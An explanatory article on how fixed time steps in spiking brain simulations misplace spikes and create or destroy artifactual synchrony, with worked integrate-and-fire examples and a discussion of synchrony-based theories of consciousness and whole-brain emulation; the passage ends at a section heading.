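# Time steps, event-driven simulation and artifactual synchrony in spiking simulations of the brain

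## Spiking neuron models, synchrony, and theories of consciousness that depend on timing

A spiking simulation of the brain is a computer model in which each nerve cell, or neuron, has a voltage that changes over time and sends brief pulses, called spikes, to the neurons it connects to. Neuroscientists use such simulations to study how networks of neurons produce rhythms, respond to stimuli and learn. In the equations, voltages change continuously, but a computer calculates them at a finite number of instants, so every simulator needs a rule for choosing those instants. Most simulators advance all neurons together by a fixed time step, written *h*, and round the time of each spike to the resulting grid. This rounding can make simulated neurons fire together when they would fire at different times in the exact solution of the same equations. Artifactual synchrony is synchrony that appears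 in the numerical solution but not in the exact one.

Some neuroscientists have proposed that a brain is conscious of something only when the neurons involved fire in close synchrony. If they are right, the time step of a sufficiently detailed brain simulation could affect whether the simulation is conscious and what it is conscious of.

### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is among the simplest spiking models. It leaves out the cell's shape and the chemistry behind a spike, and keeps one variable, the voltage *V* across the cell's membrane:

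$$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E_L) + R\,[I_e + I_{syn}(t)]$$

The first term on the right is the leak. Without input, *V* drifts back towards its resting value $E_L$, covering about 63% of the remaining distance in each membrane time constant $\tau_m$. The second term is the input, which consists of a constant external current $I_e$ and the current $I_{syn}$ caused by other neurons. The membrane resistance *R* converts current into voltage. A separate rule produces spikes. When *V* reaches the threshold $V_{th}$, the neuron emits a spike, and *V* drops to a reset value $V_{reset}$ and stays there for a refractory period $t_{ref}$, during which the neuron cannot fire again.

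Typical numbers appear in NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, a worked example for users of the NEST simulator. The time constant is 10 ms, rest and reset are both 0 mV, and the threshold is 20 mV. The constant current of 575 picoamperes (pA) would by itself carry the voltage to 23 mV, so the neuron keeps crossing the threshold at regular intervals. The climb from reset to threshold takes

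$$T = \tau_m \ln\frac{R I_e + E_L - V_{reset}}{R I_e + E_L - V_{th}} = 10 \times \ln\frac{23}{3} \approx 20.4 \text{ ms}$$

With a refractory period of 0.25 ms on top, an unconnected neuron fires between 48 and 49 times a second.

Connections add the synaptic current. After a neuron fires, a synaptic delay passes (0.25 ms in the NEST example) before the spike has any effect on the receiving cell. There it causes a current that rises and then dies away. If *s* is the time since the spike's arrival, the current is

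$$I(s) = w\,\frac{s}{\tau_{syn}}\,e^{\,1 - s/\tau_{syn}}$$

which peaks at the value *w*, the strength of the connection, when *s* equals the synaptic time constant $\tau_{syn}$, here about 1.65 ms. $I_{syn}$ is the sum of these currents over all the spikes that have arrived. The strongest connection in the example is 5 pA, so one spike hardly matters next to the constant 575 pA. But the network has 128 neurons, each connected to all of them, and if they all fire at once the currents add up to 640 pA.

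Coincidence matters even more in a simpler version that *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* (Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, 2007) uses to test simulators. This neuron has no constant current, and its voltage ranges from 0 to a threshold of 1. Each incoming spike raises the voltage instantly by 0.1, and the voltage decays with a time constant of 20 ms. Twelve spikes arriving together make the neuron fire, but if they are spread evenly over 100 ms, the voltage never rises above 0.3.

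### Two ways to run the model

A clock-driven simulation updates every neuron at each time step, calculating its state at time *t* + *h* from its state at time *t*. The program then checks every voltage against the threshold. For each neuron that has reached it, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and passes the spike to the receiving neurons, scheduling delivery for a later step if there is a synaptic delay. This method works for any neuron model and is easy to program, but it introduces numerical error because spikes in the basic version can occur only at the time steps.

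A smaller step reduces the error but takes more computing time, since halving *h* doubles the number of updates. Brette and colleagues give a rough estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per neuron per second and a step of 0.1 ms, a simulator performs about as many updates as spike deliveries, and each update usually takes more computation than a delivery. If the step in such a network is made smaller, updates soon take up most of the computing time.

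An event-driven simulation has no fixed time step. The program keeps a sorted list of when each neuron will next fire if it receives no further input. It takes the earliest entry, advances simulated time to it, resets the neuron that fires, updates the neurons that receive the spike, and recalculates when each of them will next fire. Only the first entry is certain, because any new spike can advance, postpone or cancel the others. If the model includes transmission delays, spikes in transit go into a separate queue. The method requires a formula for the voltage at any later time and a way to find the next threshold crossing. Simple integrate-and-fire models allow both. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the ion currents that generate a spike, have no explicit solution, which is one reason clock-driven simulators remain more common.

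### What synchrony is, and how to measure it

Neurons are synchronous when they fire at nearly the same time. The synchrony measure *S*, which NEST takes from a 1998 paper by Hansel and colleagues, works on voltages and so needs no decision about how near is near enough. Let $\bar V(t)$ be the average voltage of all *N* neurons at time *t*. Then

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\,[\bar V(t)]}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_t\,[V_i(t)]}$$

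where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance over time. The denominator is how much a typical single neuron's voltage fluctuates; the numerator is how much of that fluctuation survives averaging over the population.

If the voltages of four neurons step repeatedly through 0, 5, 10 and 15 mV, each has a variance of 31.25 mV². If all four neurons are at the same point in the cycle, their average steps through the same values, so its variance is also 31.25 mV² and *S* = 1. If they are evenly staggered, so that one neuron is at each of the four values at every moment, the average stays at 7.5 mV, its variance is zero and *S* = 0. Real voltages climb smoothly and leave a small ripple in the average, and *N* neurons that fluctuate independently give an *S* of about 1/*N*, or 0.008 for 128 neurons. Low values in a large network therefore indicate asynchrony even though they are not exactly zero.

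In a third arrangement, two of the four neurons fire together and the other two fire together half a cycle later. The average alternates between 5 and 10 mV, its variance is 6.25, and *S* is only 0.2, although every spike coincides with another one. Because *S* describes the population as a whole, it can understate synchrony within groups, which is the kind that matters most in the theories of binding below.

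Synchrony is easy to confuse with a high firing rate, but the four neurons fire equally often in all three arrangements, and only their relative timing differs. In *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure*, Zemliak, Mayer and colleagues (2024) found that their simulated visual cortex fired more synchronously when the line segments in a picture fitted together as parts of one figure. The difference between pictures disappeared when they randomly shifted the individual spikes in time, so it had come from the timing of the spikes and not from how many there were.

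A population rhythm is a regular rise and fall in the activity of the whole group, and it is distinct from synchrony. Each of the evenly staggered neurons fires regularly, and with the NEST parameters its frequency would be in the gamma range (roughly 30 to 100 Hz), yet the group has almost no rhythm. A network can also have a clear gamma rhythm while its spikes scatter over several milliseconds of each cycle. A single volley of simultaneous spikes that never repeats is synchronous but has no rhythm.

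### Binding by synchrony

Different areas of the visual cortex respond to different features of an object, such as its motion or colour, but a person sees one object. The binding problem is how the neurons involved come to act as a unit. Christoph von der Malsburg had suggested that they do it by firing at about the same time. According to Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) were the first to tie binding explicitly to a theory of consciousness, in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*. In their account, attention selects an object and synchronizes the spikes of the neurons that respond to it in oscillations of around 40 Hz, or about 25 ms per cycle, and so places the object in working memory. The oscillations carry no further information. Crick and Koch's theory mainly required correlated firing, which they called "semi-synchronous",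 and they considered oscillation the most plausible way to get it. Their evidence came largely from cats, in which two neurons some 7 mm apart oscillated more closely in step when a single moving bar stimulated both than when two shorter, separate bars did. Most of those cats were under light anaesthesia, which makes the recordings better evidence about binding than about awareness, though similar oscillations also appeared in alert cats.

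Andreas Engel, Wolf Singer and their co-workers made a tighter claim about timing. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (Engel, Fries and colleagues, 1999) proposes that millisecond-scale synchrony both binds signals together and selects them, because downstream neurons respond better to spikes that arrive together. Only well-synchronized responses would then gain access to consciousness. Engel and colleagues rejected the label "40-Hz thesis" because they considered synchrony the essential feature, and signals can be synchronous without oscillating. They also called synchrony only one of the necessary conditions for awareness, so it would not be sufficient by itself. Their main experiment used binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and perception switches between the two. In the primary visual cortex of awake cats, the synchrony of the responses changed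 with the picture the animal was perceiving, but the average level of activity did not. A later review, *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001), repeats the claim cautiously, saying that precision in the millisecond range "may be crucial for conscious processing".

### The dynamic core

Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman observed that every conscious scene is unified and differs from a vast number of others that might have occurred in its place. In a 1998 paper in *Science*, they inferred that the underlying neural process must be both integrated and highly differentiated. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, condense the hypothesis into two principles. First, a group of neurons contributes directly to experience only if it belongs to a distributed cluster that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds and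 whose members interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. Second, that cluster must have a large repertoire of activity patterns. Tononi and Edelman called the cluster the dynamic core because its membership keeps changing.

The timing claim here appears to be about two orders of magnitude looser than Engel's. But reentry integrates the core. This is the continuous two-way signalling among areas of the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011), in *Biology of consciousness*, write that reentry can produce synchronous, time-locked activity, which they regard as essential for connecting the functions of different areas. They also mention evidence that the core may integrate signals in intervals at a rate of about 10 Hz. So the hypothesis involves at least two timescales, and the precision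 each of these theories needs from a simulator has to be calculated separately.

More synchrony is not always better for a dynamic core. In a generalized seizure, or in deep sleep without dreams, large parts of the brain are active in unison, but consciousness is absent. Sarasso and colleagues explain this by the second principle: the activity is integrated but stereotyped, and the repertoire has collapsed.

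### How well the theories stand

Both proposals are contested, binding by synchrony more sharply. In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) reviewed it critically and pointed out that it demands a lot of each neuron, which must signal how well a stimulus suits it while also carrying a tag for the group it belongs to. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected that synchrony might merely accompany consciousness, or be a remote precondition of it, like the brain's oxygen supply. Engel and colleagues conceded that the rivalry experiment does not prove a causal role. Proving one would require abolishing synchrony without changing any other relevant feature of the activity, and they thought such an experiment in vertebrates very unlikely in the near future. The closest work they could cite was in insects, where a drug that blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates impaired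 the animals' ability to tell stimuli apart. This is decent evidence that synchrony plays some role in perception, but it is not evidence about awareness.

It is also unclear when synchrony would be needed. Antti Revonsuo's group found stronger gamma activity while people were fusing a dot pattern into a three-dimensional figure, but not while they continued to look at it. Engel and colleagues replied that the viewers were practised and had no task to do once they saw the figure, which is possible, but they offered this as a guess and proposed an experiment to test it. A quarter of a century later, Zemliak and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether spike synchrony serves binding or is a byproduct, and they propose another function, that it registers how familiar a stimulus is.

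The dynamic core hypothesis has done better on its broad predictions. Sarasso and colleagues collected 182 studies of brain complexity, and in every one that compared conscious with unconscious states, complexity was higher in the conscious states. Those studies relied on EEG, magnetoencephalography and functional MRI, which pool the activity of many cells. They support the link between consciousness and a large repertoire of integrated states, but provide almost no evidence about how precisely individual spikes must be timed.

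### Whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce a particular brain closely enough to preserve its functions. The usual idea is to scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its neurons and connections, and run the result as a model that would remember what the original person remembered and react as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. If anyone does, the people running the emulation will need to know whether it is conscious, since a conscious emulation could suffer, and pausing, copying or deleting it might wrong it.

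The time step matters to an emulation's consciousness only if something other than living tissue can be conscious. Edelman and colleagues thought the evidence was sufficient to consider designing and building a conscious artifact. If simulated spikes can play the same role as biological ones, then on a theory like Engel's, an emulation whose spikes drift out of step may lose a necessary condition of awareness. Artifactual synchrony could not create consciousness by itself, but it might bind features that the original brain kept apart, and so change what the emulation experiences. On the dynamic core hypothesis, spurious synchrony throughout the network could shrink the repertoire of states and push the emulation toward a seizure.

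Behaviour would be an imperfect check on synchrony. A large change in synchrony would probably alter behaviour, because spikes that arrive together drive the receiving neurons harder, but a smaller one might leave speech and action much as they were. The neurologist Martin Kurthen objected that experiments of this type explain conscious behaviour and not consciousness itself. Engel and colleagues largely accepted the caution, and the gap between explaining the two is wider for an emulation than for a cat. An operator who took these theories seriously would have to examine the spike times themselves and know how many of the coincidences came from the simulation's time grid.

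## How a fixed time step misplaces spikes

Timing errors can enter at every stage of a clock-driven update, as the simulator calculates the new voltage, tests it against the threshold, resets it and delivers spikes. Most of these errors show up in a single neuron with constant input, for which a formula gives the exact spike times.

Take the neuron from the NEST example, without its connections and its refractory period. Its constant current of 575 pA drives the voltage towards 23 mV with a time constant of 10 ms, so at time *t* after a reset

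$$V(t) = 23\,(1 - e^{-t/10})$$

The exact neuron reaches the 20 mV threshold and fires every 20.37 ms, and its 49th spike comes at 998.1 ms.

### Approximate integration between spikes

The simplest way to advance the voltage is Euler's method, which assumes that the slope at the start of a step lasts for the whole step:

$$V(t+h) = V(t) + h\,\frac{23 - V(t)}{10}$$

The true slope falls as the voltage rises, so Euler's method overshoots. With a 1 ms step, it gives 14.98 mV after 10 ms instead of the exact 14.54 mV. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate the slope at several points within the step and combine the results. The second-order version gives 14.52 mV at 10 ms, and the fourth-order version is within a hundred-thousandth of a millivolt of the exact value. A method's order is a measure of how fast its error shrinks as the step gets smaller. Halving the step roughly halves the error of Euler's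 method, which is first-order, and divides the errors of the second- and fourth-order methods by roughly 4 and 16.

This error is a bigger problem in models that calculate the whole shape of a spike, because the voltage changes very quickly during a spike. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* shows the first spike of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron from a model of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, calculated with a second-order Runge–Kutta method. The curve was wrong with a step of 0.05 ms and began to take the right shape at 0.03 ms. The simulations used a step of 0.005 ms.

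### Exact subthreshold integration

For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a program can avoid the error between spikes altogether. The equation is linear, and over any interval *h* the distance between the voltage and 23 mV shrinks by the factor $e^{-h/10}$. For a 1 ms step this gives

$$V(t+1) = 0.905\,V(t) + 2.19$$

apart from the rounding of the two constants. This is the true solution sampled at 1 ms intervals, and a formula of the same kind holds for a step of any length.

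Synaptic currents make the calculation longer but do not change the principle. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, describe the neuron by a list of three numbers, *y*. Two are the synaptic current *I* and the voltage *V*. The third is $dI/dt + I/\tau_{syn}$, which the program needs because the current after each spike first rises and then decays. With the resting voltage at zero and no constant current, the three obey

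$$\frac{dy}{dt} = A\,y, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1/\tau_{syn} & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1/\tau_{syn} & 0 \\ 0 & 1/C & -1/\tau_m \end{pmatrix}$$

where *C* is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge (250 picofarads in the example neuron). The program advances the three numbers by

$$y(t+h) = P(h)\,y(t) + x(t+h)$$

Here *P*(*h*) is the matrix exponential $e^{Ah}$, a three-by-three table of numbers the program calculates once before the simulation starts. *x*(*t* + *h*) contains the spikes that arrive at *t* + *h*. Their effects add, so the program sums their strengths *w*, multiplies the sum by $e/\tau_{syn}$ and adds the result to the first of the three numbers. A constant current also adds a fixed amount at each step.

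Exact integration needs a synaptic current whose shape solves a linear differential equation with constant coefficients. According to NEST Simulator's *Integrating neural models using exact integration*, the rising and decaying current used here meets that condition. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are not linear, so they still require an approximate method. Exact integration is still in use. *NESTML* (Linssen, Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes a modelling language whose software works out the matrix automatically whenever a neuron's equations allow it.

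The word "exact" applies only to the voltage between spikes. The update formula is valid only if incoming spikes arrive at grid points and the neuron itself does not fire during the step. The linear equations do not include the threshold or the reset. If the voltage is below 20 mV at *t* and above it at *t* + *h*, the neuron fired during the step, but a grid-bound program does not calculate when. Brette and colleagues point out that such a simulation is approximate even when it solves the differential equations exactly.

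### Late spikes and late resets

Suppose the voltage crosses the threshold at *t* + *δ*, where *δ* is more than zero and at most *h*. The program notices at the end of the step and records the spike at *t* + *h*. The error *σ* in the spike's time is

$$\sigma = (t+h) - (t+\delta) = h - \delta, \qquad 0 \le \sigma < h$$

If the voltage was correct at the start of the step, the spike is never early, and it is late by at most one time step, *h*. If crossings are equally likely anywhere within a step, the average delay is *h*/2.

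This bound applies to one spike at a time. On a 1 ms grid, the example neuron is at 19.89 mV after 20 ms and at 20.18 mV after 21 ms, so the program records the first spike at 21 ms, which is 0.63 ms late. It also resets the voltage to zero at 21 ms. The exact neuron was back at zero at 20.37 ms and has already climbed to 1.41 mV. The simulated neuron starts its second climb 0.63 ms behind, takes another 21 ms and loses another 0.63 ms. After *n* spikes its lag is

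$$n\,(21 - 20.37) \approx 0.63\,n \text{ ms}$$

After 16 spikes the lag is about half a period, so the simulated neuron fires midway between the spikes of the exact one. After 49 spikes the lag is about 31 ms, or one and a half periods. In the first second of simulated time, the program produces 47 spikes instead of 49.

Nearly all of this lag comes from the late reset. If the program reset the voltage at the true crossing time and rounded only the recorded spike times up to the grid, it would record the 49th spike at 999 ms, 0.9 ms late, and later spikes would be off by at most 1 ms.

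The table compares the methods on this neuron. The exact values are 20.37 ms for the period and 998.1 ms for the 49th spike.

| Method between spikes | Time step | Period | 49th spike | Error at 49th spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 ms | 20 ms | 980.0 ms | 18.1 ms early |
| Runge–Kutta, second or fourth order | 1 ms | 21 ms | 1,029.0 ms | 30.9 ms late |
| Exact integration | 1 ms | 21 ms | 1,029.0 ms | 30.9 ms late |
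| Euler | 0.1 ms | 20.3 ms | 994.7 ms | 3.4 ms early |
| Runge–Kutta, second or fourth order | 0.1 ms | 20.4 ms | 999.6 ms | 1.5 ms late |
| Exact integration | 0.1 ms | 20.4 ms | 999.6 ms | 1.5 ms late |

With a 1 ms time step, Euler's method comes closest to the correct spike time, but only by luck. Its voltage is too high, so the neuron fires early, and rounding the spike time up to the grid cancels part of that error. With a 0.1 ms step, it is the least accurate of the methods.

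A smaller step does not always improve the result for a particular neuron. With exact integration, steps of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 ms all give this neuron a period of 20.4 ms, because 20.4 is a multiple of each step and the previous grid point always falls before the crossing. A researcher who halved the step from 0.1 to 0.05 ms would see no change and might conclude that the period was accurate, but a step of 0.01 ms gives 20.37 ms. The grid also erases differences between neurons. On a 1 ms grid, every constant current from about 570 to 578 pA produces a period of exactly 21 ms, so neurons that should drift apart can stay synchronized.

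A constant current is an unfavourable case because, unlike varying input, it cannot correct the neuron's timing once it has slipped. *EvtSNN*, which presents an event-driven simulator, compares its voltages with those from the clock-driven simulator Brian2. The two sometimes disagreed about a spike, but their voltages tended to converge again afterwards, probably because the leak removes the effect of earlier states, so the voltage depends mainly on recent input. Agreement was close at a step of 0.01 ms, but at 1 ms the firing pattern changed. The paper concludes that the error of clock-driven simulation is often small enough to ignore. This is reasonable for neurons that follow a strong external signal, but less so for neurons that fire at their own pace or for a network in which most of the input consists of other neurons' misplaced spikes.

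### Why a higher-order integrator does not help

In the table, the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method does no better than the second-order one, and neither does exact integration. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, explain why. If a neuron crosses the threshold at *t* + *δ*, it has the rest of the step, *h* − *δ*, in which to climb away from the reset value. Its true voltage at the end of the step is about

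$$V(t+h) \approx V_{reset} + \dot V\,(h-\delta)$$

where $\dot V$ is the slope just after the reset. A program that resets at the grid point sets the voltage to $V_{reset}$ and loses the second term, which can be as large as $\dot V h$. In the example the slope is 2.3 mV per millisecond and the remaining time is 0.63 ms, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.45 mV, close to the actual 1.41 mV.

The number of spikes in a second of simulated time hardly depends on the step. If a neuron fires *N* times and the integrator between spikes has order *p*, the total error is at most about

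$$a\,h^p + N\,b\,h$$

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the model. Going from 1 ms to 0.1 ms with a fourth-order method divides the first term by 10,000 and the second by only 10. Very soon the second term is practically the whole error, and from then on the total falls only in proportion to *h*. (For a single neuron it falls in jumps, as the 20.4 ms periods show, but the bound shrinks steadily.)

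Shelley and Tao tested this on a ring of 128 identical neurons that excited one another. They simulated one second, in which each neuron fired about 11 times, and compared the final voltages with those from a run at a step of about 0.0016 ms. The standard second- and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods had almost the same errors as a first-order method. They report that a first-order method would need a step of a billionth of a second to get six correct digits, or a billion updates per neuron for each simulated second. Their fourth-order method with corrected spike times and resets needed a step of 0.5 ms for the same accuracy. Hansel, Mato and colleagues had already analysed the problem and proposed a simple correction in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* (1998).

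### Incoming spikes moved to the grid

In the grid-bound program that Morrison and colleagues describe, each neuron has a row of storage slots, one for each coming time step. When another neuron fires, the program adds the connection's strength to the slot for the step in which the spike is due. Each slot holds only the sum of these strengths, so the program loses the order and spacing of the spikes within that step.

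If all neurons fire on grid points and all synaptic delays are multiples of *h*, spikes also arrive on grid points, so any error in their arrival times comes only from their emission times. The simulation does additional rounding when input spikes have times that aren't tied to the grid, such as random background spikes generated in continuous time or spikes recorded from an animal.

That rounding can create spikes. Suppose a neuron with the same time constant and threshold is at rest with no constant current, and two incoming spikes each raise its voltage instantly by 10.2 mV. If they arrive at 0.1 and 0.9 ms, the first contribution has decayed to 9.4 mV by the time the second arrives, so the voltage peaks at 19.6 mV and the neuron does not fire. On a 1 ms grid, both take effect at 1 ms, the voltage reaches 20.4 mV and the neuron fires. Linssen and colleagues illustrate the same effect in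 a simulation with a 1 ms time step, which produces a spike that is absent from an event-driven simulation of the same neuron. The timing error of such a spike has no bound, because the exact solution contains no spike to compare it with.

Morrison and colleagues compared the effects of rounding input and output spike times to the grid. They gave a neuron a constant current and about 16,000 random excitatory and inhibitory input spikes per second, at times that did not lie on the grid, and it fired 12.7 times a second. When the program used the exact arrival times but still emitted spikes on the grid, the spike times were about as inaccurate as when it rounded both. When it calculated the emission times precisely but left the inputs on the grid, the voltage error still fell only in proportion to the time step *h*. Accuracy improved greatly only when the program used precise times for both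 inputs and outputs.

### Missed threshold crossings

A grid-bound program tests at the end of each step whether the voltage is above the threshold. If it is, the voltage must have crossed the threshold during the step. But if the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back below it between two tests, the program misses the spike. Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues (2018), in *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons*, describe the standard test as sufficient but not necessary for a crossing.

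A fixed time step can miss a spike when excitation and inhibition arrive in the same step. If an excitatory spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by 21 mV at 0.2 ms and an inhibitory one lowers it by 5 mV at 0.6 ms, the neuron fires at 0.2 ms in an exact simulation. On a 1 ms grid, the program adds the two inputs and gets 16 mV, which is below threshold, so it records no spike. Because the neuron isn't reset, its later voltage is also wrong.

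Krishnan and colleagues compared the standard test with one that detects every crossing, and found that the standard test missed fewer than one spike in 100 million in biologically relevant settings. In a network of 100,000 neurons that each fire ten times a second, that would be less than one missed spike per 100 seconds. However, their program also tested the voltage whenever a spike arrived. A program that tests it only at grid points, with a coarse step, has far fewer chances to catch a brief crossing. Zheng, Tonnelier and Martinez (2009), in *Voltage-stepping schemes for the simulation of spiking neural networks*, warn that even one undetected spike may change a network's behaviour dramatically. At the short steps common in research, though, missed crossings probably cause much less error than late spikes and resets, which occur almost every time a neuron fires.

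### Delays and refractory periods as multiples of *h*

A grid-bound program can deliver spikes only at grid points, so every synaptic delay has to be a whole number of steps, and at least one. With a delay of zero, a spike emitted at *t* + *h* would reach some neurons at *t* + *h* and others at *t* + 2*h*, depending on the order in which the program updated them.

The 0.25 ms delay in the NEST example does not fit a 0.1 ms grid, so a modeller has to choose 0.2 or 0.3 ms. On a 1 ms grid the shortest possible delay is 1 ms, four times the intended value. This error in the delay is the same for every spike that uses the connection, whereas the error in a spike's emission time depends on when the neuron crosses threshold within the step.

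The same restriction applies to refractory periods. In the grid-bound program of Morrison and colleagues, the refractory period must be a nonzero multiple of *h*, and the shortest interval between two spikes of a neuron is the refractory period plus one step. With a refractory period of 2 ms and a step of 1 ms, a neuron can fire at most once every 3 ms, however strong its input.

Changing the time step can therefore change the model as well as the accuracy of its solution. If a modeller rounds a 0.25 ms delay to 0.3 ms on one grid and keeps it at 0.25 ms on a finer one, a difference between the runs may come from the delay rather than the spike times. Morrison and colleagues avoided this when they compared step sizes in a network by setting both the delay and the refractory period to 0.25 ms, their largest step, and using only steps that divide it evenly.

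## How misplaced spikes create or destroy synchrony

Synchrony in a simulation counts as artifactual only if it is absent from the exact solution of the same model, with the same equations, connections, delays, inputs and starting voltages. Any difference between the numerical and the exact solution then comes from the program's method of calculation. In terms of the synchrony measure *S*, the error at time step *h* is

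$$\Delta S(h) = S_h - S_{exact}$$

ΔS is positive when the simulation has more synchrony than the equations imply, and negative when it has less. For most networks no formula gives $S_{exact}$, so researchers estimate it from a run with a much smaller step, or from one with off-grid spikes, whose times can fall anywhere within a step. *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* (2022) describes the synchronization that comes from exchanging spikes on a grid as a pure simulation artifact, which disappears as the step approaches zero. So if synchrony fades as the step shrinks while the delays and refractory periods stay the same, the synchrony is an artifact of the step size.

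The comparison has to use a statistic such as *S*, measured over a long run, because individual spikes may never match. Morrison and colleagues point out that their network of 12,800 neurons is chaotic, so even adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding in the last digit and soon produces entirely different spikes. Two correct simulations of such a network will differ in nearly every spike but still have about the same *S*.

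### Coincidences that have other causes

People who analyse spikes usually divide time into bins and count spikes in the same bin as synchronous. *Finding neural assemblies with frequent item set mining* defines synchrony this way. Wide bins produce many chance coincidences. Two unrelated neurons that each fire 5 times a second share a 10 ms bin about once every 4 seconds, but a 0.1 ms bin only about once every 400 seconds. Cessac (2011) notes in *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks* that analysts of real data commonly use bins of 10 to 20 ms, which make all the spikes within a bin appear simultaneous.

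Binning is done after the spikes have occurred, so it can't affect later spikes, but rounding spike times inside a simulator can, because the network continues from the rounded times. The simulation time step and the bin width are chosen separately. Zemliak and colleagues, for example, simulated their model of visual cortex with a time step of 0.005 ms and analysed its spikes in 0.5 ms bins.

The width of the counting window also helps distinguish recorded synchrony from simulated synchrony. *Subthreshold moment analysis of neuronal populations driven by synchronous synaptic inputs* reports that in experiments, the measured correlation between neurons falls to zero as the window width approaches zero. Spikes that a simulator has rounded to the same grid point have identical times, so they coincide in any window, however short. A correlation that persists in windows much shorter than the time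 step *h* therefore suggests that spikes were rounded to the grid, or that some events in the model really are simultaneous.

But spikes with the same time stamp need not be evidence of synchrony. If 100,000 neurons each fire 5 times a second, a simulation with a 0.1 ms step puts about

$$100{,}000 \times 5 \times 0.0001 = 50$$

spikes on every grid point, even if the neurons have nothing to do with one another. For independent neurons the count varies from step to step by about √50, or 7. Synchrony would show up as much larger swings, for example 500 spikes in one step and none in the next nine. If each neuron receives input from a tenth of the others, about five of the 50 spikes reach it, and they arrive together instead of spread over 0.1 ms. A membrane with a time constant of 10 ms hardly responds to the difference.

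A program can also sort spikes into time slots without rounding their times. The event-driven simulator in *Introducing numerical bounds to improve event-based neural network simulation* (2008) does this to find the next event quickly, but stores each event's time at full numerical precision. The paper calls that precision crucial for avoiding artificial synchrony.

Some synchrony comes from the model's equations. If all of a neuron's outgoing connections have a delay of exactly 1 ms, its spike reaches every target at the same instant, and the targets may fire together even in the exact solution. This can still be a modelling mistake if the modeller chose equal delays only because the time grid allowed nothing finer. *Reproducing Polychronization* describes such synchronization artifacts, caused by delays in whole milliseconds. Calculating the spike times more precisely would not remove them,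 because they also occur in the exact solution of the model with rounded delays.

Excitation can also synchronize a network without a time grid. In *Stability of synchronization under stochastic perturbations* (2016), each spike raises the voltage of every other neuron by 0.75 mV, and the threshold is 15 mV above the reset value. Twenty spikes are enough to bring a neuron from reset to threshold, so a few early spikes can set off the rest in a cascade. Without noise, such a network synchronizes within a finite time. An event-driven simulation would show the same synchrony, and ΔS would be zero.

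### Two pairs of unconnected neurons

The simplest case of artifactual synchrony needs two neurons and no connection between them. Take two copies of the single neuron from the previous section. One receives a constant current of 570 pA and the other 575 pA. Their exact periods are

$$T_1 = 10 \ln\frac{22.8}{2.8} \approx 20.97 \text{ ms}, \qquad T_2 = 10 \ln\frac{23}{3} \approx 20.37 \text{ ms}$$

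If both start from reset at the same moment, the second neuron fires 0.60 ms before the first in the first cycle, 1.2 ms before it in the second, and so on. It gains a whole cycle after

$$\frac{T_1 T_2}{T_1 - T_2} \approx 709 \text{ ms}$$

or about 0.71 s, and then the slip begins again. Over many such slips the neurons spend equal time at every relative timing. Their voltages are uncorrelated on average, and *S* is 0.5, the value for two independent neurons.

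On a 1 ms grid, a program detects both threshold crossings at 21 ms and resets both neurons at that time. This repeats every cycle, so the neurons fire together for the rest of the simulation. Their voltages rise and fall in proportion, and *S* is 1 to four decimal places. ΔS is 0.5, and none of it comes from an interaction between the neurons.

The result on the grid also depends on when the neurons started. If the second neuron starts 10 ms behind the first, it stays 10 ms behind indefinitely, and *S* remains at about 0.26, below the exact value. In the exact solution, the starting times stop mattering after a few slips.

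A second pair shows the opposite error, a loss of synchrony. Currents of 569.5 and 570 pA give exact periods of 21.03 and 20.97 ms, a difference of 0.063 ms per cycle, so the neurons take about 7 seconds to slip a full cycle. Because these periods fall just either side of 21 ms, a 1 ms grid rounds them up to 22 and 21 ms, and the pair slips a full cycle in 462 ms. After 11 spikes, the simulated neurons are 11 ms apart, or about half a cycle, when they should be 0.7 ms apart. Over the first 462 ms, *S* is about 0.9 in the exact solution and 0.5 on the grid.

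Whether the grid locks a pair or drives it apart depends on where the two periods fall. If both lie between the same two multiples of *h*, the neurons lock. If a multiple of *h* lies between them, they differ by at least a whole step per cycle, however close the true periods are. A smaller step makes both mistakes smaller, as the time each pair takes to slip one cycle shows:

| Currents | Exact | *h* = 1 ms | *h* = 0.1 ms | *h* = 0.01 ms |
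|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 and 575 pA | 0.71 s | never | 0.71 s | 0.70 s |
| 569.5 and 570 pA | 7.0 s | 0.46 s | 4.4 s | 7.4 s |

With a 0.1 ms step, the first pair's slip rate is correct to within 1%, but the second pair still slips far too fast. The closer two neurons' true periods are, the finer the step must be, because the rounding error has to be small compared with the difference between the periods, not just the periods themselves.

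### How rounding acts through connections

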